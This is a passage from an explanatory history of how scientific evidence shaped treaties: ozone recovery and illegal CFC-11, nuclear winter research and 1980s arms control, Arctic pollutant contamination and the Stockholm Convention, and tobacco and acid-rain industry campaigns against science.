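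Falkner is right that a deadline would have meant little without substitutes. But companies had shown little interest in finding them while regulation seemed unlikely. DuPont shelved its research in the early 1980s, when estimates of the danger were falling, revived it in 1986, and raised spending on it to more than $45 million a year by 1989. The substitutes therefore can't be treated as an explanation separate from the science. The science made regulation likely, the prospect of regulation made research worthwhile, and the results made it easier for governments to agree to stricter limits.

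### Illegal CFC-11 and the recovery

By 2010 the protocol had banned nearly all CFC production worldwide. In 2018 scientists who measure the air at remote stations reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since about 2012, although they should have been falling. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government acted, and emissions soon fell again.

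The treaty has no inspectors who could have found these factories. Scientists detected the violation from far away because CFCs last a long time and mix through the atmosphere. Dhomse, Feng and colleagues estimated the additional emissions at about 13,000 tons a year and calculated that ten years of such illegal production would delay the disappearance of the ozone hole by a few years.

A legal source of emissions may now be a bigger problem. The protocol exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Governments had assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are far higher than those assumptions implied. These leaks and debris from spacecraft could together delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed*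 (2026).

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of the recovery, because the weather affects it so much. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) reported that the amount of missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of about 25 million square kilometers at the height of the season. NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency, attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, said the hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometers larger if the air still held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000. It was also shallower than other large holes, according to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026).

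The concentration of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere is a steadier measure of recovery. It peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. If countries keep to current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In September 2026 WMO warned that the network of stations tracking this recovery is shrinking, as reported in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). Having fewer stations would also make it harder to detect new production of CFC-11.

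## Nuclear winter and arms control, 1982–1991

In October 1983, five American scientists announced that smoke from a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter", leaving the Northern Hemisphere dark and freezing for months. The United States and the Soviet Union signed major arms treaties in 1987 and 1991, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, later said the research had encouraged him to act. It may have, but the main terms of both treaties closely follow proposals the United States had made before anyone published the theory.

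### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion over a city starts fires, and the blast starts more by tearing buildings apart. Burning wood, plastic, asphalt and oil give off soot, which absorbs sunlight very well. If the fires merge into a firestorm, a column of hot air can carry the soot to the edge of the stratosphere. Sunlight then heats the soot and the air around it, which makes both rise further. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years.

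The soot keeps the upper air warm and the ground dark and cold. Crops are very sensitive to such cooling. *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (Sagan, 1983) points out that the 1815 eruption of Tambora, a volcano in Indonesia, cooled the world by only about 1°C. Yet the frosts were so severe that people in Europe and America called 1816 the year without a summer.

Nuclear tests had not shown that smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight. The superpowers exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before 1963, but over many years, and mostly over deserts, tundra and coral islands where little could burn. In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War* (1982), the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks made the first serious estimate of the smoke and concluded that it would cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least half and possibly by more than 99 percent. According to Lawrence Badash's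 history *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, cited by Malhotra and Jaworek (2023) in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, nuclear experts at the US Defense Department were embarrassed to admit that they had never considered the possibility.

### The TTAPS calculation

Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear Winter*, then calculated the temperature using a model they had developed to study volcanic eruptions. The study became known as TTAPS, from the initials of its five authors. The best known was Carl Sagan, an astronomer and television presenter who had worked on the atmosphere of Mars.

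Their model was one-dimensional, like the models that failed to predict the Antarctic ozone hole. It covered a single column of air, so it ignored horizontal movement.

The group ran several dozen war scenarios. In the main one, 10,400 explosions released 5,000 megatons, a fifth of it on cities and industry. The group assumed that 12,000 square kilometers of inner cities would burn, consuming 10 grams of material per square centimeter, and that 1.1 percent of this material would rise as smoke, or about 13 million tons. Another 230,000 square kilometers of suburbs would burn less intensely but produce more smoke per ton burned, adding about 124 million tons.

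Small changes in these assumptions could greatly change the predicted effects. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 million tons of smoke. If the suburbs produced half as much smoke as the group assumed, the total from cities and suburbs would fall from about 137 million tons to 75 million, below that threshold.

In the model, many wars of several thousand megatons reduced sunlight to a few percent of normal and inland temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Recovery took months or longer. Sagan thought a drop of 12 to 15°C would be enough to eliminate American wheat and corn production.

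In a scenario for a much smaller war, 1,000 explosions totaling 100 megatons burned the centers of 100 cities, and the sky became about as dark as in the main scenario. But for this case the group assumed that 3.3 percent of the burned material would become smoke, three times the figure it used for inner cities in the main scenario.

Almost 100 scientists discussed the findings at a closed meeting in April 1983. The researchers then announced them at a large public conference in Washington, almost two months before *Science* published the paper. The early announcement drew attention to the theory but also made it easier for opponents to call it propaganda.

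### Why the cooling shrank

Sagan knew that a one-dimensional model overestimated the cooling. He expected a three-dimensional model to lower the estimate by about 30 percent, for example from a drop of 40°C to one of 30°C, which would still be catastrophic.

The reduction turned out to be larger. *Nuclear winter reappraised* (Thompson and Schneider, 1986) reported results from a three-dimensional model at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. In the model, a summer war cooled land in the northern middle latitudes by an average of roughly 10 to 15°C, less than half the TTAPS figure, and the worst of the cold lasted weeks instead of months.

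Three-dimensional models predicted less cooling mainly because winds carried heat over the land from the ocean, which holds so much heat that its surface cools by only a few degrees. The smoke also spread unevenly, so sunlight got through the gaps, and rain removed more of the smoke. A war in January would cool the northern continents much less than one in July, because they get little sunlight in winter anyway.

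Thompson and Schneider concluded that the theory's most apocalyptic predictions, such as human extinction, were now extremely unlikely. They also saw no sharp threshold beyond which the climate would collapse. Some people began to speak of a "nuclear autumn".

An international assessment by SCOPE, a scientific committee on environmental problems, concluded that famine after a nuclear war could kill more people than the explosions, including many in countries that had not been attacked. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries took part, according to Malone's *Nuclear Winter*. In 1990 the TTAPS scientists lowered their estimates of the cooling, as Browne reported that year in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*.

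### Opposite policies from the same finding

Sagan argued that the finding required deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. He estimated, very roughly, that the threshold for causing a nuclear winter lay between 500 and 2,000 warheads. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, those meant for each other's homelands. He wanted to cut them by more than 90 percent, leaving enough to deter an attack but too few to cause a nuclear winter, even if leaders or computers made mistakes.

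Others thought the solution was to change the weapons. A one-kiloton warhead that burrows a few meters into the ground before exploding can destroy a missile silo without setting a city on fire. Sagan accepted that even several thousand such explosions might not cause a nuclear winter. But he objected that the new weapons would be ideal for a surprise attack, because the attacker would no longer have to fear the climatic effects. The other side would probably respond by building missile defenses, and for years both countries would have the new weapons alongside enough old ones to cause a nuclear winter.

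In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Supporters of missile defense said that such a shield could stop most warheads before they started fires. Sagan replied that even optimists expected 5 to 30 percent of warheads to get through. In the main TTAPS scenario, that would mean roughly 500 to 3,100 explosions, enough to reach his threshold. This was a good argument against relying on a shield while arsenals stayed large, but it was weaker if governments cut their arsenals first.

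In *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil (1991) found that both hawks and doves had responded ideologically to the theory of nuclear winter. Hawks used it to argue for limited nuclear strikes, new weapons and missile defense, while doves used it to argue for arms control or disarmament. Rueter and Kalil gave more credit to a third group of analysts, whom they called the pragmatic center.

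Some prominent participants in the nuclear winter debate had settled views on nuclear weapons before it began. Noel Gayler, a retired admiral who testified at a congressional hearing on nuclear war in July 1984, had already called for halving the arsenals. Albert Wohlstetter, who had defended the Safeguard missile defense in 1969, had long favored more accurate weapons and argued for them again in his 1985 article on nuclear winter.

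The theory also made nuclear war more frightening, which should strengthen deterrence by making leaders more careful. But it made a threat to start one less believable, because the attacker would suffer even if nobody fired back. In a January 1985 paper, J. J. Gertler, an analyst at RAND, worried that allies in Western Europe might stop believing the United States' promise to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend them. He recommended smaller nuclear weapons, more conventional weapons and a policy of not striking cities or forests.

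The Defense Department's official position was that nuclear winter required no change in policy. In March 1985 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger reported to Congress that the theory only strengthened the case for preventing war, which American policy already did. Reagan's science adviser called the report "mostly mush". Congress asked for a fuller report, and in 1986 the department repeated its position, drawing on Edward Teller, who considered the TTAPS conclusions speculative.

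Malhotra and Jaworek reviewed declassified documents for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They found that some American and NATO officials privately took the theory much more seriously. These officials feared that it would undermine nuclear strategy and tried to play it down in public. Researchers at the Livermore weapons laboratory had broadly confirmed the TTAPS conclusions while listing many uncertainties. In its reports, the department treated those uncertainties as a reason to leave policy alone.

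Either superpower could have acted without a treaty. If burning the enemy's cities would ruin the attacker's own harvest, a government has a selfish reason to stop targeting them. Rueter and Kalil noted in 1991 that the Pentagon had not done so and was still seeking large warheads. Malhotra and Jaworek likewise found that nuclear winter had no evident effect on plans for using nuclear weapons. That finding suits their argument that officials should pay more attention to the subject, and much of the war planning is still secret. But Weinberger does not discuss nuclear winter in his 1990 memoir of his years at the Pentagon, which suggests that it did not trouble him much.

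### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

Both leaders knew about the theory. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, Reagan said that many reputable scientists believed a nuclear war could have no winner because it would wipe out the Earth as people knew it. He mentioned the year without a summer and asked what a whole nuclear war would do if one volcano could do that. Sagan had used the same example, so Reagan had evidently encountered the argument in some form. However, he was promoting missile defense at the time.

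Gorbachev told an interviewer in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. The climate scientist Alan Robock, who has studied nuclear winter since the 1980s, cites this statement as evidence that the research helped end the arms race. He also points out that the number of warheads in the world began to fall after 1986, well before the Soviet Union collapsed. The collapse therefore could not have started the decline, but Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 could have.

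At their first summit, in November 1985, Reagan and Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". This famous statement is weaker evidence of the influence of nuclear winter research than it seems, because Reagan had used the same words in a radio address in April 1982, before the Crutzen–Birks and TTAPS papers appeared. The 1987 INF Treaty begins by recognizing that nuclear war would have devastating consequences for all mankind, but that language also predates the research, since it appears in the ABM Treaty of 1972.

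The theory had even less to do with the terms of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In November 1981, Reagan had already proposed eliminating the most important of these missiles. The treaty removed almost 2,700 missiles but left tens of thousands of other nuclear weapons, far above Sagan's threshold.

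The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of July 1991 limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. The ballistic missile limit was close to the 5,000 or so that Reagan had proposed in May 1982. Together the two countries could keep 12,000 warheads, six times the upper end of Sagan's range. Negotiators trying to prevent a nuclear winter would have had little reason to choose that number.

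The theory could still have influenced the Soviet decision to accept terms that Moscow had rejected for years. By 1983, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had produced their own evidence with a crude three-dimensional simulation, in which temperatures fell by 15 to more than 40°C over much of the globe within 40 days. They had adapted an American climate model, so their result was only partly independent.

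The Soviet government therefore had the finding from its own experts well before it changed its position. On November 23, 1983, three weeks after the Washington conference, its negotiators walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles because American missiles were arriving in West Germany. They returned to arms talks in 1985, and the breakthrough came under Gorbachev.

Gorbachev had other reasons to compromise. He wanted to spend less on the military and more on reforming the economy, and the new American missiles could reach Soviet targets within minutes. The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 showed him how hard it was to cope with even one burning reactor. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles depend on limits to Reagan's missile defense program, which opened the way to the INF Treaty.

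Research on nuclear winter may well have strengthened Gorbachev's belief that the arms race was senseless. His own statement is the best evidence for this, but he made it 13 years after the INF Treaty.

### Newer models and the dispute over soot

Interest in nuclear winter faded with the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Robock, Toon and others began using modern climate models. These models cover the stratosphere in more detail, and the soot in them rises higher and stays up longer than in most 1980s models. The cold is less extreme than in TTAPS but can last for a decade. According to research described in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), a war between the United States and Russia could cool the world as much as the last Ice Age did, even with today's smaller arsenals.

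Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) combined a climate model with models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. These estimates assume that international food trade stops, and they depend heavily on the amount of soot. For wars between India and Pakistan, the estimated number of people without food after two years ranged from about 255 million with 5 million tons of soot to about 2.5 billion with 47 million tons.

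Scientists at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, argued in 2018 that much less soot would reach the stratosphere. Robock's group replied that the Los Alamos team had simulated a fire in an area with too little to burn. According to Ross, university scientists have generally found severe climate effects, while weapons laboratory scientists have doubted them. He suspects that the laboratories' interest in new weapons affects their scientists' judgment, though he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real.

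Congress asked the National Academies to review the evidence, but their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not settle the dispute. The committee did no modeling of its own but proposed scenarios for future studies, ranging from one explosion to 2,000. It criticized earlier work for assuming much larger wars than today's arsenals allow. Some of the biggest remaining uncertainties were how much material modern cities contain, how much of it would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The committee called for several research groups to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do.

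Research on nuclear winter has probably had more influence on countries without nuclear weapons than on nuclear-armed ones, because they could starve as a result of a war they took no part in and have no arsenals to give up. Ross says the prospect of severe climate disruption was an important reason they supported the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017. By December 2026, 75 countries had committed to abolishing the weapons, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, and essentially all are modernizing or expanding their arsenals.

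In December 2024 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of its kind since 1988. Its report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Only Britain, France and Russia voted against the proposal in the assembly's disarmament committee.

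## Arctic contamination and the Stockholm Convention, 1987–2001

A nuclear winter would harm countries that took no part in the war. In the late 1980s, researchers found a milder version of this problem among Inuit in northern Quebec, whose breast milk contained high levels of pesticides and industrial chemicals used mostly thousands of kilometers away.

In May 2001 governments signed the Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts persistent organic pollutants worldwide. Inuit leaders say the Arctic research persuaded governments to act. But rich countries had already banned most of these chemicals at home, so the treaty initially cost them little.

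### How pollution moves north and up the food chain

Persistent organic pollutants are carbon-based chemicals that break down very slowly, build up in living things, travel long distances and harm people or wildlife. They include DDT, an insecticide, and polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), which manufacturers once used in electrical equipment.

Many of these chemicals evaporate slowly in warm weather. The wind carries the vapor until it reaches colder air, where it condenses onto soil, plants or water. When the weather warms, some of it evaporates again and moves on. Over the years, this "grasshopper effect" shifts chemicals toward the poles. They tend to stay in the Arctic because the cold slows both evaporation and decay.

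Even so, Arctic seawater contains only traces of them. High levels in people come from the food chain. The chemicals dissolve much better in fat than in water, and an animal that burns the fat in its food for energy can't easily get rid of the chemicals dissolved in it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fat in plankton contains 10 parts per billion of PCBs, and that fish, seals and people each keep half the PCBs they eat. A fish that has eaten 10 kilograms of plankton fat for each kilogram of its own fat will have 50 parts per billion in that fat. A seal that has eaten 20 kilograms of fish fat for each kilogram of its own will have 500, and a woman who has eaten 4 kilograms of seal fat for each kilogram of her own will have 1,000. That is a hundred times the level in plankton fat, and the fat in her milk will contain about as much as her body fat.

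Her baby gets a much larger dose for its size than she does. If she weighs 60 kilograms and eats 30 grams of seal fat a day, she takes in 15 micrograms of PCBs, or 0.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. A five-kilogram baby who drinks 30 grams of milk fat a day takes in 30 micrograms, or 6 micrograms per kilogram.

### The milk from Nunavik

Éric Dewailly, a public health researcher, was studying pollutants in the milk of women in southern Quebec when a midwife from Nunavik, the Inuit region in the north of the province, offered him samples. Nunavik had no heavy industry and almost no farming, so Dewailly expected the milk to be nearly free of pollutants and a useful baseline for the southern samples.

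The first milk samples, from 24 women, reached the laboratory in 1987. The PCB readings were so high that laboratory staff suspected something had contaminated the milk on the way. Further tests confirmed the readings, and Dewailly, Nantel and Weber published the results in *High levels of PCBs in breast milk of inuit women* (1989).

The finding should have been less surprising, because biologists already knew that northern marine mammals contained similar chemicals. The paper cites a 1984 Canadian review on the subject. But hardly anyone had tested the people who ate the animals.

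Because 24 women is a small group, the researchers collected another 109 samples in 1989 and 1990. They measured PCBs along with dioxins and furans, which are toxic by-products of burning waste and of some industrial processes. *Breast milk contamination by PCDDs, PCDFs and PCBs in Arctic Québec* reported concentrations 2 to 10 times those in milk from southern Quebec. Dewailly, Ayotte and colleagues then measured individual PCBs in milk fat and the fat of local animals. They concluded in *Inuit Exposure to Organochlorines Through the Aquatic Food Chain in Arctic Québec* (1993) that Inuit mothers had the highest levels known in people exposed through the food chain.

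Like the St. Louis tooth survey, these studies measured exposure, not illness. The researchers said they needed more results before they could advise Inuit women about diet or breastfeeding.

### Finding the source

Canada needed to know where the chemicals came from before it could ask other countries to act. One possible source was the chain of radar stations that the United States and Canada had built across the Arctic during the Cold War, with PCBs in the equipment. Researchers found heavy contamination around some stations, but it fell off within a few tens of kilometers. The stations couldn't explain PCBs across the whole region, or pesticides such as toxaphene, which farmers had used on cotton far to the south.

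Much of this work came from the Northern Contaminants Program, which Canada set up in 1991 and which Indigenous organizations helped manage. The eight Arctic countries started the Arctic Monitoring and Assessment Programme the same year. Both published major assessments in 1997.

Ministers of the Arctic Council, the eight countries' forum, received a longer, 859-page version of the international assessment in Iqaluit, Canada, in September 1998. According to Down To Earth's *Poisoned land*, the assessment reported that PCB levels in Inuit women's milk were five times as high as in southern Canada, and levels of the pesticide chlordane were ten times as high.

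The assessments came too late to have started the treaty talks, since UNEP's governing council had asked for a review of twelve pollutants in 1995 and launched the negotiations in February 1997. Earlier Arctic research is more likely to have prompted the talks. From about 1990, Canada and Sweden led work on these pollutants under the 1979 European air pollution convention, to which Canada and the United States also belonged. That work produced a regional protocol, signed in Aarhus, Denmark, on June 24, 1998, which covered 16 substances, including all twelve on the UN list.

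The UN talks opened in Montreal five days later. Many of the governments taking part had just accepted limits on every substance under discussion. The main questions now were whether the rest of the world would accept those limits and who would pay.

### What Inuit negotiators added

The measurements alone left governments an easier option, which was to tell Inuit to eat something else. Inuit representatives could explain why this wouldn't work. The Inuit Circumpolar Council, which represents Inuit in four countries, has pointed out that seal, whale and walrus supplied much of their nutrition. Food from the south was expensive and often less healthy, and hunting was central to Inuit culture. For Inuit, the only good solution was to stop the pollution at its source.

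Four northern Indigenous organizations in Canada formed a coalition that spoke at all five negotiating sessions and was later joined by a Russian organization. The coalition shifted attention from contaminant levels in parts per billion to whether a mother could safely feed her baby. Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who led the Canadian branch of the Inuit organization, became the coalition's best-known voice. In 1999 the Inuit gave UNEP a carving of a mother and child, which is often displayed at the convention's meetings, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2021), a service that reports on environmental talks.

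Watt-Cloutier also made it harder to present the treaty as a rich-country project. Inuit lived in wealthy states but had gained little from the chemicals, and she said they did not want an agreement that protected them but harmed people elsewhere.

The convention's preamble mentions the dangers to the Arctic and its Indigenous communities. The Inuit Circumpolar Council's *Inuit applaud Canada's leadership and the global effort to eliminate toxic substances* says that no legally binding global treaty had singled them out before. It credits the Canadian and international research programs with the data "needed to persuade the globe", but the council had worked closely with both programs and was not a neutral judge. A preamble imposes no duties, and it is hard to identify a binding limit that would have been different without the coalition. Watt-Cloutier's praise for the Canadian delegation,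 which she said had listened to northern peoples, suggests that the coalition's clearest influence was on Canada.

The research had a more visible effect on the rules for adding chemicals to the convention. A chemical normally qualifies as persistent if more than half of it remains after two months in water or six months in soil. To be added, it must also build up in living things, do harm, and be able to travel far from its source. Finding worrying amounts in a remote region such as the Arctic is one way to meet the last requirement. Any global treaty would probably have needed such a test, but Arctic monitoring gave governments a practical way to apply it.

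### A cheap agreement for rich countries

Representatives of 111 countries came to Stockholm for the signing, according to Downie and Fenge's *Northern Lights against POPs*. The treaty initially covered twelve substances: nine pesticides (including hexachlorobenzene, which also had industrial uses), PCBs, dioxins and furans. Few of the rich countries had much left to give up, since the United States had banned most uses of DDT in 1972 and the manufacture of PCBs in 1979, and other rich countries had similar laws.

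These national bans were working before the treaty existed. In southern Finland, the average level of one common PCB in breast milk fell by about two thirds between 1987 and 2000, according to figures in *Levels and trends of contaminants in humans of the Arctic*. The level kept falling after 2001, but the convention can explain at most that later part of the decline.

The low cost explains why rich countries agreed easily, but it explains the timing less well. Most of the bans were in place by the early 1980s, when nobody was negotiating a global treaty. In the following years, evidence emerged that a national ban could not protect a country's own northern population. Canada could stop its farmers from using toxaphene, but the wind still carried it in from abroad. The end of the Cold War also made it easier for Arctic countries to cooperate, and concern grew about chemicals that disrupt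 hormones.

Cost also explains much of why the convention treats some substances more strictly than others. The convention required countries to eliminate most of the pesticides, with some temporary exemptions. PCBs were still inside millions of working transformers, so governments had until 2025 to take the PCBs out of use. Dioxins and furans came from incinerators and factories in rich countries. The convention required governments to reduce these releases but set no overall limit, even though the evidence of harm was at least as strong for dioxins as for the pesticides.

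Poorer countries had different costs to weigh, because some still used the pesticides and had old stockpiles to destroy. Rich countries promised money to help cover the additional costs, as they had for the ozone treaty.

### The exception for DDT

DDT was the hardest of the twelve chemicals to give up. Health workers spray it on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest, to protect people from malaria. Malaria was killing roughly a million people a year, most of them young children in Africa. But a breakdown product of DDT was among the most abundant pollutants in Inuit women's breast milk.

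The environmental group WWF campaigned for a worldwide ban on DDT by 2007. Hundreds of malaria specialists and other scientists objected that poor countries had no equally good and affordable replacement.

In 1996 South Africa's malaria program began replacing DDT with pyrethroids, another group of insecticides. A mosquito species that had almost disappeared from the country returned, and it was resistant to pyrethroids. Reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. Heavy rain and resistance to malaria drugs also contributed. South Africa went back to DDT in 2000, and cases fell sharply, helped by a new drug. The final negotiating session for the Stockholm Convention took place in Johannesburg that December.

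Governments decided to restrict DDT instead of eliminating it. A country may use it against insects that spread disease if it registers, follows World Health Organization guidelines and has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. It must report on its use every three years. The convention set no end date, but the parties regularly review whether they still need DDT.

If governments had set the terms by evidence of harm, they would probably have treated DDT like the other pesticides. They gave more weight to evidence of its usefulness, because a complete ban could have led to many deaths. But they did ban its use on crops, where most DDT had once been used and where farmers had substitutes. Spraying walls takes much less DDT than spraying fields, so the exception probably reduced the benefit to the Arctic only slightly.

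### Chemicals that people still use

The convention entered into force in 2004 and now has 186 parties. Since 2005, a committee of 31 experts nominated by governments has reviewed proposals to add chemicals to the convention. It first checks a chemical against the screening criteria, then judges whether its spread is likely to cause significant harm, and finally considers the alternatives and the costs of controlling it. The conference of all parties then decides. Under the convention, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from moving forward.

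Governments have listed every chemical the committee has recommended, more than 20 so far, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). Many were still in wide use, which suggests that governments will accept burdensome restrictions, although they have often reduced the burden with exemptions.

Chlorpyrifos, an insecticide, passed the first stage in January 2022. Some committee members then questioned how serious its effects were, which delayed the next stage until October 2023. In May 2025 governments agreed to eliminate it with 22 exemptions, according to Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention*. The exemptions include killing locusts and cattle ticks.

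The same conference listed medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible, and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, which repel water and grease, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Some exemptions last until 2041, including one for computer chips in replacement parts for older cars. Under the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), the three listings take effect for most parties on December 16, 2026. A party can opt out of a listing, and some have declared that no new listing binds them unless they ratify it.

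Governments added exemptions that the committee had not recommended. At the committee's next meeting, a Finnish member said that some countries had not checked how they used the chemicals until after the committee had finished, and that the defense industry, among others, had not supplied information in time. IPEN, a network of environmental groups, complained that countries had requested exemptions "just in case".

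That fall the committee postponed its decision on a group of brominated dioxins, which form when certain plastics burn. Up to 4,200 variants are possible, and scientists have data on only some of them. The draft assessment therefore inferred the toxicity of others from similar chlorinated dioxins, which the convention already covers. Most members who spoke wanted to proceed, but those from India, China and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing.

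The agenda for September 2026 included a revised assessment and two flame retardants, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*. One of the retardants, decabromodiphenylethane, is a common replacement for one that governments listed in 2017.

### Why the United States has not ratified

President George W. Bush endorsed the convention in April 2001, and the United States signed it the next month. Before the country could comply fully, Congress would have to amend its laws on pesticides and toxic substances. Several bills to do this failed in the 2000s.

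Members of Congress disagreed mainly about chemicals that governments might add to the convention later. The original twelve were less of an obstacle because American companies had little business left to lose. Environmental groups and many Democrats wanted the United States to control newly listed chemicals promptly. The chemical industry and many Republicans wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to weigh costs and benefits separately. Some bills would also have limited states' power to set stricter rules. The convention would have let the United States decide on each new chemical individually, but Congress could not agree on how to make those decisions.

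The United States therefore attends the committee's meetings only as an observer. In 2025 its representative said there was enough evidence that the more heavily brominated dioxins met the criteria, but could not vote on whether to proceed.

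## Industry campaigns against scientific evidence, 1953–2026

The chemical industry objected to the Stockholm Convention mainly over costs and who would control new rules. Cigarette makers and fossil fuel companies also disputed the evidence itself, sometimes after their own scientists had accepted it. They funded favorable research, magnified real uncertainties and called for more study before anyone acted. They constantly warned about the expense, and they or their allies attacked individual scientists.

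Industry campaigns against scientific evidence can delay regulation, but it is harder to show that they have decided a treaty's outcome. In the most famous case, the US rejection of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, they probably mattered less than many critics of the fossil fuel industry believe.

### What the tobacco companies wrote down

In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 they created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which paid for studies and promoted scientists who doubted the link. As long as research continued, the companies could tell smokers that the question was still open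 without having to fake any results.

The sugar industry had already set up its own research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* recounts that such papers became public only in the 1990s, through leaks and lawsuits, and showed that the industry had known its products were addictive and caused cancer. A planning document written in 1989 for a large British company acknowledged that voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work, but companies promoted them anyway, partly to head off effective laws.

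The World Health Organization's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, 39 years after the US Surgeon General warned that smoking was dangerous. New evidence of harm can hardly explain the timing. *The FCTC Turns 10* argues that proof of disease and proven remedies should have been enough, but that knowing what the industry was doing and challenging it also became crucial. The tobacco companies' internal documents helped with this, and Weishaar, Collin and colleagues (2012) later used them in *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* to study how the companies had responded to the planned convention.

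Article 5.3 of the convention requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, but it has not ended the industry's influence. When New Zealand, a party to the convention, repealed a strict tobacco law in 2024, members of the governing coalition regularly repeated industry arguments, though perhaps not deliberately, according to *Looking back and planning ahead*.

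The tobacco convention shows that governments can agree on a treaty that a rich and experienced industry opposes. It now has more than 180 parties, most of which are not home to a big cigarette company. The United States, which has big cigarette companies, signed the convention in 2004 but has never ratified it.

### The American dispute over acid rain

In the early 1980s, American power companies and coal producers disputed that acid rain was killing fish and trees. For two years, President Ronald Reagan's administration said there was too little research to take a position, The Harvard Crimson reported in 1984. A ten-year federal research program had begun in 1980, so waiting for its results could mean waiting until 1990.

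In 1982 the White House science office appointed a panel to review the technical work done for talks with Canada. Its chairman was William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. In June 1983 the panel publicly called for cuts in sulfur emissions, but its final report did not appear until 1984.

The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway claim in *Merchants of Doubt* that Nierenberg worked with the White House to weaken that report. According to Kastens (2011), in *In which I encounter a "Merchant Of Doubt"*, panel members told Oreskes and Conway that, without their knowledge, Nierenberg had changed the executive summary after the panel approved it. LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, a study guide to the book, adds that the physicist Fred Singer wrote an appendix arguing that there were too few data to justify action. Singer was the only panel member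 the White House had chosen directly.

In *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt*, edited by Hamblin (2011), the historian of physics Spencer Weart finds the documents on the altered summary convincing but thinks the change made little difference, because "nobody was fooled". His evidence is a New York Times article from June 1983, which cannot show how people read a summary issued the following year. Oreskes and Conway (2010) had already made this objection in *Difference between interim and final acid-rain reports*, when Nierenberg's relatives quoted the Times in his defense.

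Still, the panel's call for cuts had been public for a year. In a comment below Kastens's article, Nierenberg's son says that the final report repeated it unequivocally. The administration had resisted controls before the panel existed and continued to resist them, so the new summary was probably convenient for the administration but didn't change its policy.

Some of the uncertainty about acid rain was real. Congress's auditing agency said that policymakers had to weigh avoidable environmental damage against the cost of controls that might prove unwarranted (GAO 1984). Edward Krug, a soil scientist in the federal research program, later said the program had found acid rain to be a nuisance and not a catastrophe, according to *Acid Test* (1992), a sympathetic article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Industry was not alone in attacking scientists whose findings were inconvenient. *Reason*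 reports that the Environmental Protection Agency, which favored controls, described Krug as a scientist of "limited credibility" and then had to retract the accusation.

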